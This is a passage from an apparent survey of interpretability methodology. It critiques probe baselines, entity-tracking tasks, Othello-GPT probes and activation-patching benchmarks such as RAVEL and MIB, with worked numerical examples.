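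The text is the model's only information about a user, so a test can't remove every cue, but a better test could use cues that take knowledge to interpret. For example, a user who mentions watching the first Moon landing live is not twenty, but a classifier can't infer this if its training data never paired that phrase with an age label.

### Items with misleading wording

*Structured but Silent* tests probes on requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. For each request to an AI system, the probes predict separately whether the system must look something up, process information, or change something in the outside world. In one misleading example, a user asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists. The title suggests a live inventory check, but the request includes the number.

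The table shows how often each method got all three answers right. The probe is on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Ordinary requests (%) | Misleading requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 94.02 | 60.45 |
| Word counts | 83.26 | 38.64 |
| Word and character sequences | 85.98 | 35.91 |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.13 | 37.27 |

The probe's lead over the best baseline grows from 8 points to 22. Probes on three other models also scored between 58% and 62% on the misleading requests. This is good evidence that the probes use more than the cues available to the baselines.

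The probe also lost a third of its accuracy, so misleading words do affect it. Its advantage shrank too, from closing 57% of the gap between the best baseline and perfect accuracy on ordinary requests to closing 36% on misleading ones. The selection of items may also have helped the probe, because it favoured requests that language models can interpret. GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests, and *Structured but Silent* kept only those that a second language model labelled correctly without seeing the intended answer.

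Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, instead looked for wording cues in their probes' decisions. The probes predict which of 16 relations a sentence expresses, such as a bridge crossing a river, from the outputs of the model's attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another). The probe and the last step of each head are both sums, so the researchers could divide the evidence for a prediction exactly among the tokens of the text. They then checked whether the tokens that contributed the most evidence were also the words most typical of the predicted relation in the training examples.

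The overall match was weak, with an average correlation of about 0.1 in all four models. Only 5.3% to 7.7% of the probes' errors strongly fitted the pattern expected if the probes relied on typical words. Popovič and Färber conclude that such cues may contribute to the probes' predictions but don't primarily drive them. Still, nearly half of the positive evidence fell on words typical of the predicted relation, and the probes were more precise for relations whose example sentences resembled one another.

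The small share of errors is also weak evidence that the probe ignores wording. A wording cue that correlates with the label mostly produces correct answers, so counting errors misses most of the cases where the probe relies on it. For example, a probe that uses the word "bridge" to predict the relation "crosses" will usually be right.

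## Situations described in a text: separating the state from the words that mention it

A story that puts an apple in a box has to name both the apple and the box, so a probe that detects only those two names can appear to have found the apple's location. Unlike a city's latitude, the apple's location is the writer's choice, so researchers can write stories in which the words mentioned don't reveal it.

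### A crossed design in numbers

Suppose each story places an apple and a key in two boxes, as in "The apple is in Box 1. The key is in Box 2." In 90% of the stories the apple is in Box 1 and the key is in Box 2, and in the rest they are swapped. A predictor given only an object's name can be right 90% of the time by answering "Box 1" for the apple and "Box 2" for the key. A crossed design uses both arrangements equally often, so this predictor is right only 50% of the time.

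Crossing the names doesn't affect a predictor that looks up the right sentence. A last-mention rule, for example, answers with the last box named in the same sentence as the object. This rule fails when a story moves the object without naming it, so it gives the right answer after "Sam moves the apple to Box 2" but not after "Sam swaps the contents of the boxes". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

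| Stories | Name only | First box named with the object | Last box named with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moves, 90% in the usual arrangement | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| No moves, crossed | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Crossed, each object moved by name in half of the stories | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Crossed, contents swapped in half of the stories | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Moving objects by name shows when a probe has found only the starting position. But the last-mention rule still gets every answer right in these cases, and its accuracy falls to chance only on the swaps.

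A slightly better rule reverses the last mention whenever the story contains a swap, and it scores 100% on the bottom row. If the stories contain zero, one, two or three swaps equally often, that rule drops to 75%, because it is wrong whenever there are two. Getting every answer right then requires working out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which amounts to tracking the state. The final state always follows from the words, so no design can make every rule based on the words fail, but a good design makes the simple ones fail.

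### Beakers and text games

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether probes can decode the state of a situation described in a text from the activations of two language models, BART and T5. They probed each model's encoder, which reads the text in both directions, so the activations for an early sentence can reflect what happens later.

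The first dataset, Alchemy, lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The probe averages the activations over the words that first describe a beaker, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and predicts what that beaker contains after the instructions. The second dataset comes from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. For this dataset, the probe classifies statements such as "the chest is open" as true, false or undetermined after a series of actions.

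The table shows how often each method got everything about an entity right.

| Method | Alchemy (%) | TextWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on T5, without fine-tuning on the dataset | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Best probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assume that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Most common final state of each entity | 32.4 | 81.8 |

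The probes beat every baseline, and most of their success doesn't depend on fine-tuning. Li, Nye and Andreas also considered whether the probes just match words in the text. In Alchemy, the correct description of a beaker repeats the opening description only if the beaker hasn't changed, so the baseline that assumes no change is also a word-matching baseline. They concluded that the models represent meaning in a narrow sense, as simple descriptions of a changing situation.

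In another, less reassuring test, the probe judged statements about one entity in TextWorld from the mentions of a different, randomly chosen entity, and its score on T5 fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. The model may spread information about the whole situation across the text. But the probe also receives an encoding of the statement it is judging, so it can learn how often each statement is true and score well whichever activation it reads.

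### Which states needed tracking

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) divided the Alchemy results by what had happened to each beaker. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the probed states had not changed from the start. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had held liquid was now empty. An instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" is often enough to determine that the beaker is empty, whatever it held before.

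Together these easy cases make up 87.6% of the data. The probe got 86.8% of them right, but only 3.1% of the rest, about the same as random guessing among 32 options. The baseline in the original comparison was too low, because a rule that copies the opening description unless an instruction empties the beaker could score up to 87.6% overall, well above the probe's 75.5%.

T5 may have tracked the beakers despite the 3.1% result. The probe learned from data with the same imbalance, so it could do well by predicting "unchanged" or "empty" even if the activations contained more information. Kim and Schuster likewise leave open whether the model or the setup was at fault.

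For TextWorld, they found that always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 88.5%, even after leaving out statements that never change. If that figure and the probe's 96.9% cover comparable statements, the probe closes about 73% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so the result holds up better than the one on Alchemy. A baseline that also received the actions would probably score higher, because "You close the chest" almost states the outcome.

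Single words were also a problem in an experiment on the models' behaviour. Li, Nye and Andreas gave T5 a text in which the first beaker was drained, and replaced the activations describing the second beaker with activations from a text in which the second beaker was drained. After the replacement, 75.4% of the instructions T5 generated next were consistent with both beakers being empty, up from 37.9%. Kim and Schuster object that the word "drain" is enough to indicate the final state, so the experiment mainly shows that this word had affected the copied activations. A better test would use operations whose outcome depends on the beaker's earlier contents.

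*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated language models on Alchemy using their predictions instead of probes, and its results were contrary to those of Li, Nye and Andreas. Adding the true states to the training data improved both the models' state predictions and their language modelling, which would be surprising if the models had already been tracking the beakers well.

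### A task with boxes

Kim and Schuster set out four requirements for a better test. The states shouldn't follow patterns that are common in ordinary text, such as eggs ending up in a bowl. No single word or phrase should reveal the outcome. The training and test texts should share few words, and filling slots in a memorised template shouldn't be enough to pass.

They then built a task with seven boxes and 100 kinds of object, such as a book, a rock and a brain. Each text describes what is in the boxes and then lists up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects. No operation empties a box outright. The language model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains", and only the exact set of objects counts as correct.

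Their baseline picks up to three objects at random from those named in the same clauses as the box. It uses which words appear together but ignores what happened, so it gives a minimum score for what mention alone can achieve. Of the models in the main comparison, only GPT-3.5 consistently beat this baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. GPT-3.5 still got more than a quarter of these right after seven operations on the box. GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the opening description, like the first-mention rule in the earlier example. Repeating that description gives the right answer for boxes that no operation affected, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) separates those out.

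The basic version of the task still has a shortcut that solves it completely without following the operations in order. Every operation names the objects it affects, so the last sentence that names an object always determines where it is. If that sentence contains "remove", the object is gone. Otherwise, the object is in the last box named in that sentence.

Two variants block the shortcut. One adds operations such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which don't name the objects. In the other, the text may say "the guitar" when there is a red one and a blue one, and which one it means depends on the box's current contents. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on both, but its lead nearly disappeared as the number of operations grew. Fine-tuned T5 was almost perfect on the basic version and slightly worse on the variants, where nearly all of its errors involved the new operations. A model that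 partly relied on last mentions would make errors on these same operations.

### Global state, local state and mention

The box task tests a model's answers. In May 2026, Tang and colleagues adapted it to find out what the activations contain. They used three kinds of linear probe, all of which read the activation at the last word of an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

Each of the 100 possible objects has three probes. A mention probe predicts whether the text mentions the object. A local probe predicts whether the object is now in the box that the unfinished sentence is about. A global probe predicts which of the seven boxes, if any, the object is in.

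Suppose a text starts with an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, and a clock and a jar in Box 2. It then removes the jar, moves the apple to Box 1 and asks about Box 1. The correct labels are:

| Object | Mention | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Yes | Box 1 |
| Clock | Yes | No | Box 2 |
| Jar | Yes | No | None |
| Guitar (never named) | No | No | None |

Most of the 100 objects don't appear in any given text, so a probe can score highly by answering "no" or "none" almost every time. For this reason, Tang and colleagues also scored the probes on only the objects that the text mentions. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained largely on computer code, the mention probes did well and the local probes reached nearly 0.9. The global probes stayed below 0.3, while guessing would score about 0.12.

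Even that low global score may come from the local state. If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, a predictor that knows exactly what is in Box 1 and guesses among the other six boxes for everything else scores

$$\frac{1}{7} + \frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{6} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

The 0.5 that Tang and colleagues give as chance is too low a baseline for the local score. Only about one mentioned object in seven is in the box in question, so always answering "no" would score about 0.86. Recall and precision show that the local probes detect more than mention. The probes found 63% of the objects in the box (recall), and 57% of the objects they placed there were in it (precision). A probe that detected only mention would place every named object in the box, for a recall of 100% and a precision of about 14%.

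This information appears late. At the box number in the same unfinished sentence, precision was only 9%. Probes at the box number in each operation, which predicted what that box contained so far, had a precision of 13%. Neither figure is better than the estimate for mention alone. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information once it has to complete a sentence about one of the boxes, rather than keeping a running record of them all. Probes on Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

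Neither model was good at the task in the format used for probing. CodeLlama gave the exact contents of the box at most 23% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B between 26% and 56%. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama reached 91% after one operation, but the probing experiments didn't use that format. A model that solves the task reliably might keep a fuller record.

Tang and colleagues suspect that models have little need to update the state step by step because the task's operations name the objects. A version that swapped the entire contents of boxes without naming the objects would test this.

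Their analysis of removal shows how a dataset can hide the difference between a word and a state. The sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2" makes CodeLlama less likely to name the jar in any box. In the original task every object is in only one place, so suppressing the word everywhere gives the right answer. The researchers then wrote texts with a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, removed the one in Box 0 and asked about Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left out the remaining pill 56% of the time and Llama 27%. When an object was removed and later put into another box, CodeLlama left it out 62% of the time and Llama 1%.

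### Who placed each disc in Othello

What counts as a simple rule is much less vague in board games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves and probed it for the state of each square. The moves fully determine the board, so the ceiling on accuracy is exactly 1.

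The floor has to be estimated, but its inputs can be defined precisely. Garg gave a predictor three increasingly detailed descriptions of the moves, none of which includes which discs were flipped. The most detailed one includes whether anyone has played on the square, which player did and how long ago, so it describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The probes label each square either as black, white or empty, or as mine, theirs or empty from the viewpoint of the player about to move.

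| Predictor | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: move number and square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Floor: also the most recent moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Floor: also who placed each disc | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The linear probe for black and white is less accurate than a predictor that is given who placed each disc, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has computed which discs were flipped.

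The probe's score may not be evidence that it can read who placed the discs. About 46% of the squares are empty, so a probe that detected every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73, almost exactly the score observed. This would require little more than knowing which squares the moves have mentioned.

The nonlinear probe recovers 45% of the headroom above the floor, so the activations contain information about the flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers 92%, which shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract this information when the labels are relative to the player about to move.

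The labels matter so much because whether a disc is black or white depends on the product of two variables. Let *c* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *s* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *c* × *s* is +1. If the activations encode *c* and *s* separately, a linear probe can read either of them but can't multiply them. We would therefore expect a low linear score for black and white even from a model that represents the board well in relative terms.

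Conditional probing with linear predictors supports the same conclusion. Adding the activations to the placement information lowered accuracy by 0.001 for the black and white labels and raised it by 0.18 for mine and theirs. Garg notes that a predictor with a rough rule for flips would raise the baseline accuracy. That predictor would need near-perfect accuracy to explain the 0.99.

### Renaming and nonsense words

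Researchers can't list every simple rule as neatly for ordinary text, but they can change the words and see whether the probe still works. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) did this for grammar. They trained probes on normal English sentences and tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". For example, "The dogs barked" might become "The florps trasked".

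One probe predicts which words are grammatically linked. Its accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though with BERT it still beat the strongest baseline by 20.4 points. A second probe predicts the number of links between two words, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only sentence length and word position shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2's score fell slightly below that of a baseline that links each word to its neighbour (0.580 against 0.584).

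Replacing real words with invented ones removes their meaning and their usual co-occurrence with other words, but keeps word order, sentence length, endings such as "-ed" and function words such as "the". A five-word sentence has only 125 possible sets of links between its words, and some are much more common than others, so a probe can guess many links without analysing the sentence. The drop in probe accuracy on nonsense sentences is also hard to interpret, because such sentences are unfamiliar to both the model and the probe. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes, and they recommend training on nonsense sentences as well as testing on them.

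Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested whether language models can say where objects are in short stories about someone tidying a room. When they replaced everyday objects with invented words ("pothlard" for "postcard") or unlikely objects, such as a volcano or justice, accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of that on the original stories in every model family. Pythia with 410 million parameters matched human readers, who chose correctly between two options 79.3% of the time, and models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect.

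These results make it unlikely that the models answer by association, for example by putting keys in boxes because keys are often in boxes, but they don't rule out the last-mention rule. In the paper's example stories, the right answer is always the last container named with the object, whether the object is a postcard or a pothlard. The researchers varied which object the question was about, which makes it harder to succeed by naming the last container in the story, but the answer is still the container last named with that object. Like crossing object names with boxes, renaming objects stops the name-only predictor from working but leaves the last-mention rule 100% accurate.

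When Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5 on texts about unusual objects, such as a pomelo, and tested it on texts about ordinary ones, accuracy fell only slightly. It fell substantially when the training texts also described the states and operations differently, for example with "pick up" and "container" where the test texts had "move" and "box". T5 evidently relied more on the phrasing of the operations than on the names of the objects.

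### Who goes with what

A probe can detect which people and jobs a text mentions without detecting who has which job. The probes in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) are meant to detect who has which job. From the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", they should recover the statements WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Swapping the two jobs makes both statements false but leaves the same names and jobs in the text, so detecting those names and jobs isn't enough to recover the statements.

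Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences and report that they also work when the same facts appear in a short story or in Spanish. A story removes the template, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the position of a person's job in a fixed sentence. Translation also removes most of the English vocabulary. Either change can leave the names and the order in which the text introduces people the same.

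Tang and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that models connect an entity with its attribute by marking both with their position in the text, so that the first person is matched with the first job. If so, a probe that depends on order may be reading the model's way of storing the pairing. A story that introduces both people and then gives their jobs in the opposite order would show whether the probe follows the pairing or only word order.

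Feng and colleagues also tested cases in which the models' answers were unfaithful to the text, including cases of gender bias, but the probes still recovered the facts given in the text. This is good evidence against word association, since a probe that linked nurses with women's names should have given the stereotyped answer too. However, the texts describe fixed facts, so the results don't show whether the probes would still be correct after Greg changed jobs.

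A single activation can also carry information about more than one person. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each implying one of 15 traits. At the end of each sentence about a character, their probe predicted that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. The information about the two traits lay in largely separate directions, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the probe's weights for each.

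A probe that finds "patient" in a sentence about Mark may have found George's trait, left over from the previous description. Bogdan and Lindsey resolved this ambiguity by training the probe to predict whose trait it is. Their further tests suggest that the model uses the leftover information to determine who came after whom, but not to answer questions such as who the tall person is, even though a probe can decode the answer from it.

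## Interventions: changing a property or swapping the entity

A probe can decode information that the model never uses, so researchers also edit activations and check whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the edited part affects the answer, but this doesn't show what that part represents, because an edit meant to change one property of a city may have swapped in a different city.

### Copying, adding and pinning

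The most common edit is copying, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and saves the activation at the end of the name. The researcher then runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces Paris's activation with Tokyo's at the same layer. If the model outputs "Asia", its output depends on something in that activation.

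A narrower version copies only the part of the activation that lies along certain directions. If *P* is the projection onto those directions, the edited activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{Paris}} + P\,(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h_{\text{Paris}})$$

Researchers can also edit a model's activations without a second prompt. They can add a direction *v*, such as a latitude probe's weights, to an activation *h* with strength α, giving *h*′ = *h* + α*v*. Or they can pin a neuron, a single unit in a layer, by holding its output at one number regardless of the input text.

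### Three readings of a changed answer

When copying the whole Tokyo activation over the Paris one takes full effect, the model treats Paris as Tokyo. It gives Japan as the country, Japanese as the language and Tokyo's time zone, because all these answers depend on the city's identity, which the edit has replaced. A researcher who asked only about the time zone might conclude that the activation contains a time-zone variable.

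Copying only part of the activation can have the same effect. Suppose an edit meant to transfer only Tokyo's longitude makes the model place Paris at 140° E. The edit may have replaced Paris with Tokyo, changed one stored fact about Paris, or moved Paris on an internal map. The table shows the answers to expect to other questions about Paris in each case.

| Question about Paris | Identity swap | Single-attribute edit | True relocation |
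|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude | 140° E | 140° E | 140° E |
| Latitude | 36° N | 49° N | 49° N |
| Time zone | Tokyo's | Paris's | About nine hours ahead of London |
| Language | Japanese | French | French |
| Distance to Seoul | About 1,150 km | About 9,000 km | About 1,600 km |

The longitude question can't distinguish an entity swap, a relocation and a single-attribute edit, but asking about both time zone and language can. A swap changes both answers, a relocation changes only the time zone, and a single-attribute edit changes neither.

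Changing the donor city is another good control. Adelaide is at almost the same longitude as Tokyo, but it is in the southern hemisphere and its residents speak English. A real longitude edit should have nearly the same effect with either donor. After an identity swap, answers about other properties, such as language, would depend on the donor.

### How RAVEL scores an edit

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this problem that covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The main experiments use Llama-2-7B and a subset of 800 cities and 90 question templates. The model answers about 97% of these questions correctly before any edit, so a wrong answer after an edit usually comes from the edit.

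Every test copies part of one entity's activation (the source, *E*′) into a question about another (the base, *E*). The Cause score is the share of questions about the target attribute *A* for which the model now gives the source's value. The isolation score, Iso, is the share of questions about the other attributes for which it still gives the base's value, averaged over those attributes:

$$\text{Cause} = \Pr[\text{answer about } A = A_{E'}]$$

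$$\text{Iso} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \Pr[\text{answer about } A^* = A^*_{E}]$$

Here *k* is the number of attributes. The overall score, called Disentangle, is the average of Cause and Iso.

An edit that does nothing has a Cause score near 0% and an Iso score near 100%, so its Disentangle score is about 50%. A complete identity swap also scores about 50%, because its Cause score is high and its Iso score is low. A Disentangle score near 50% is therefore uninformative unless Cause and Iso are reported separately.

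The methods differ in how they choose what to copy. The table gives their percentages for cities absent from the methods' training data, and the last column gives the average over all five kinds of entity.

| Method | What it copies | Cause | Iso | Disentangle, cities | Disentangle, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Directions of large variation that a classifier for the attribute relies on | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.5 |
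| Sparse autoencoder | Features from a network that rewrites activations using few features at a time | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from reading the attribute | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Binary mask | Individual numbers, chosen by training on the edited model's answers | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Directions, chosen by the same kind of training | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 56.5 |
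| Multi-task binary mask | As the binary mask, with training to preserve other attributes | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| Multi-task DAS | As DAS, with training to preserve other attributes | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 60.1 |

The adversarial probe is the closest of these to an ordinary probe, and it scores about the same as making no edit. The directions a classifier can read an attribute from are therefore a poor guide to what an edit must change. Copying the whole activation scored 40.5% over all entities, less than a perfect swap would. This is probably partly because the edit changes one token at one layer, and the model may already have moved information about the city to later words by then.

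The results for individual attributes show how easily a property edit can turn into a swap.

| City attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
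| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

With plain DAS, the country edit succeeds 84% of the time, but the model keeps its original answers to only 30% of the other questions. The success rate alone is therefore not strong evidence for a country variable, because in most cases the edit has changed much more than the country. Multi-task training raises the share of original answers kept to 83% but lowers the success rate to 66%. Huang and colleagues also found that separation improves with depth. For the multi-task country edit, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

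Their linear probes show how much knowing the entity contributes to accuracy. At layer 7, given new prompts about familiar entities, the probes predicted nearly every attribute perfectly, even verb definitions. For new cities, accuracy was 18% on latitude and 13% on longitude. These probes had to pick an exact value from a long list, so the low figures don't contradict the high R² of Gurnee and Tegmark's regression probes.

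### When isolation is the wrong goal

RAVEL treats any change in an attribute other than the target as an error. If an edit really moved Paris to 140° E, the time zone should change too, and RAVEL would lower the edit's score for that. Multi-task DAS trains the edit to prevent such changes, so its ideal continent edit would put Paris in Asia but keep it on European time.

A high Iso score therefore shows that a researcher can control one attribute separately from others, which is useful for testing editing methods. It doesn't show that the model has a coherent map, because a model that computed time zones from longitude would score worse than one that stored them as unrelated facts.

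Plain DAS's continent edit also changed the time zone 62% of the time. A map would produce this kind of spillover, but so would an edit that only made the word "Asia" more likely, because most time zone names in the dataset begin with the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai".

Even with multi-task training, country stayed hard to separate from language, and latitude from longitude. Country and language are closely linked in the world, but latitude and longitude can vary independently, so their entanglement is hard to explain if the model represents each one separately. Huang and colleagues point out that both have numbers as answers, so the edit may partly affect how the model chooses numbers.

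RAVEL deliberately includes attributes that depend on each other to different degrees, and it states that country entails continent. It treats a failure to separate two attributes as information about how the model organises its knowledge. A version for testing a model's map of the world could compute the correct answer after a relocation, and require the time zone to change with the longitude while the language stays the same.

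### Newer models and a random baseline

The *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies part of RAVEL to newer models. It tests edits of continent, country and language, but not of coordinates or time zone. Half of the questions are about the edited attribute, and half are about one that the edit should leave unchanged.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, November 2026) added the baseline that RAVEL lacked, which copies the same number of randomly chosen directions. The paper also tested its own method, which learns from the model's own answers instead of from pairs of prompts with known correct results. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer. The last column gives the share of the gap between the random baseline and 100% accuracy that DAS closes.

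| Model | Attribute | Random directions (%) | Whole activation (%) | DAS (%) | Muratore and Mathis (%) | DAS, share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Continent | 62 | 62 | 85 | 80 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Country | 51 | 57 | 67 | 60 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Language | 55 | 56 | 70 | 64 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Continent | 62 | 62 | 83 | 77 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Country | 51 | 53 | 64 | 63 | 0.27 |
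| Llama 3.1 8B | Language | 57 | 57 | 70 | 67 | 0.30 |

The random baseline is probably above 50% because two cities sometimes share an attribute, and then leaving the answer unchanged is correct. A baseline of 62% for continent would mean that about 24% of the city pairs are on the same continent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can generally be separated, with weaker evidence in Llama. Compared with the random baseline, though, the separation is far from complete, and a score of 64% for country is modest.

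In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (May 2026), Li, Tan and colleagues used multi-task DAS to train a language edit on Llama 3.1 8B. It was even weaker, with an accuracy of only 14.3% on held-out tests. They then linked each pair of cities for which the edit gave the right answer in both directions, and looked for groups in which nearly all the cities were linked. One group was mostly English-speaking cities and another was mostly Spanish-speaking ones. The edit was about 98% accurate within each group but mostly failed between languages.

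Li and colleagues conclude that the edited directions capture a few coarse language clusters instead of language in general. A simpler possibility is that the edit does almost nothing. Copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer unchanged, so an edit with no effect would be right for every such pair. The random baseline for language in Llama implies that such an edit would be right for 12% to 14% of all pairs when the question is about language. If the 14.3% covers the same kind of question, it is no better than an edit with no effect, and the 98% within each group is not evidence that the edited directions represent language. Such tests need pairs of cities for which the edit should change the answer.

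### City coordinates and country answers

Soon after Gurnee and Tegmark published their maps, Chen, Gan and colleagues at Harvard tested whether models use such coordinates. In *More than Correlation* (2023), they trained probes for latitude and longitude on two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then changed a city's activation in small steps, each chosen to bring the probe's prediction closer to a target location. With a linear probe, each step adds a combination of the probe's latitude and longitude directions.

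In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used a separate classifier to predict a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Pushing the model's activations towards the city's true coordinates raised the classifier's accuracy, pushing them away lowered it, and random noise had no effect. When they pushed the activations for Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but Japan was still the top answer.

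Chen and colleagues also tested which word GPT-Neo predicted after a city's name and "is located in the country of". Eighty steps towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while eighty steps away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They suggest that the model was already close to its best possible performance, so extra precision could add little. But the two edits may also differ greatly in size. Steps towards the target shrink as the probe's error approaches zero, whereas with a squared-error loss the steps away keep growing. After eighty steps away, the activation may be unlike any that the model normally produces, which could ruin its answers regardless of what the direction represents. The next-word experiment has no random edit of the same size to rule this out.

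The shifts in the country scores look like a relocation, but plain country labels predict them too. If the activations contain only a yes-or-no feature for each country, the probe's latitude direction is the sum of these features weighted by latitude, and likewise for longitude. Adding *a* times the latitude direction and *b* times the longitude direction changes the feature for country *c* by

$$\Delta_c = a \cdot \text{lat}_c + b \cdot \text{lon}_c$$

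Buenos Aires is south and west of Tokyo, so *a* and *b* are both negative. The features for countries in the south and west therefore rise, and those for countries in the north and east fall.

A real map can produce the same pattern. If each country's score depends on its squared distance from the city's represented position, moving that position changes the differences between the scores in the same way. The final answer should differ, however. On a map, an edit just large enough to make the probe read Buenos Aires should give Argentina the highest score. If the model uses country features instead, and there are 100 countries with latitudes typically 30 degrees from the equator and longitudes typically 70 degrees from Greenwich, the same edit would leave Japan far ahead, lowering its feature only from 1 to about 0.92 and raising Argentina's from 0 to about 0.05.

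If the edit did bring the probe's reading all the way to Buenos Aires, the unchanged answer slightly favours the country labels. But the classifier may also use information that the edit didn't change, such as the city's name.

The study's strongest result is that opposite edits had opposite effects while noise had none. This is good evidence that later layers use information along the probe's directions, which a probe score alone can't show. The results don't look like a complete identity swap or a change confined to the coordinates. But they don't distinguish a change in the entity's location from a change in its country membership, because all the test questions were about countries.

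To better distinguish a change of location from a change of country, one could train the probe on a random point for each country, then push Tokyo towards Argentina's random point. If Argentina's score rose as much as before, the effect would not depend on true geography. Asking about language would also help, because changing the country should usually change the language, while moving the city doesn't have to.

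### A neuron for dates, and edits of birth years

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama-2-7B uses date information by intervening on a single neuron in layer 19, whose output correlates at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts stating that a work by a named creator "was written in 19", so the next token had to supply the decade. They set the neuron's output to the same value at every token of the prompt, and repeated this for a range of values. Changing the value changed the predicted decade for the one song, one film and one book they tried. For comparison, they also intervened on nine other neurons from the same layer.

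Two points strongly favour the experiment. An identity swap is unlikely, because one number can hardly replace all the information the model stores about a song. The neuron also came to track dates through ordinary next-word training, without date labels.

It is less clear what the edit changed. It pinned the neuron at every token, including the last one, where the model is about to write a digit. The neuron might encode the work's release date, or it might only make certain digits more likely after "19". Pinning it only at the title's tokens would better test whether it encodes the date. Researchers could also ask the model how old the song was in 2000, since a later release date should give a smaller number. A prompt where the model completes a hotel room number starting with "19" would be a useful control, because a neuron for release dates should have little effect on the answer.

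RAVEL's Nobel laureates provide a stricter test of editing dates. For laureates absent from the training data, multi-task DAS made the model give the source person's birth year only 2.0% of the time, with an Iso score of 85.2%. For laureates in the training data but with new prompts, it succeeded 12.3% of the time. Edits to the prize year succeeded 4.0% of the time for new laureates and 27.4% of the time for familiar laureates with new prompts. Edits to gender succeeded 78.0% of the time even for new laureates.

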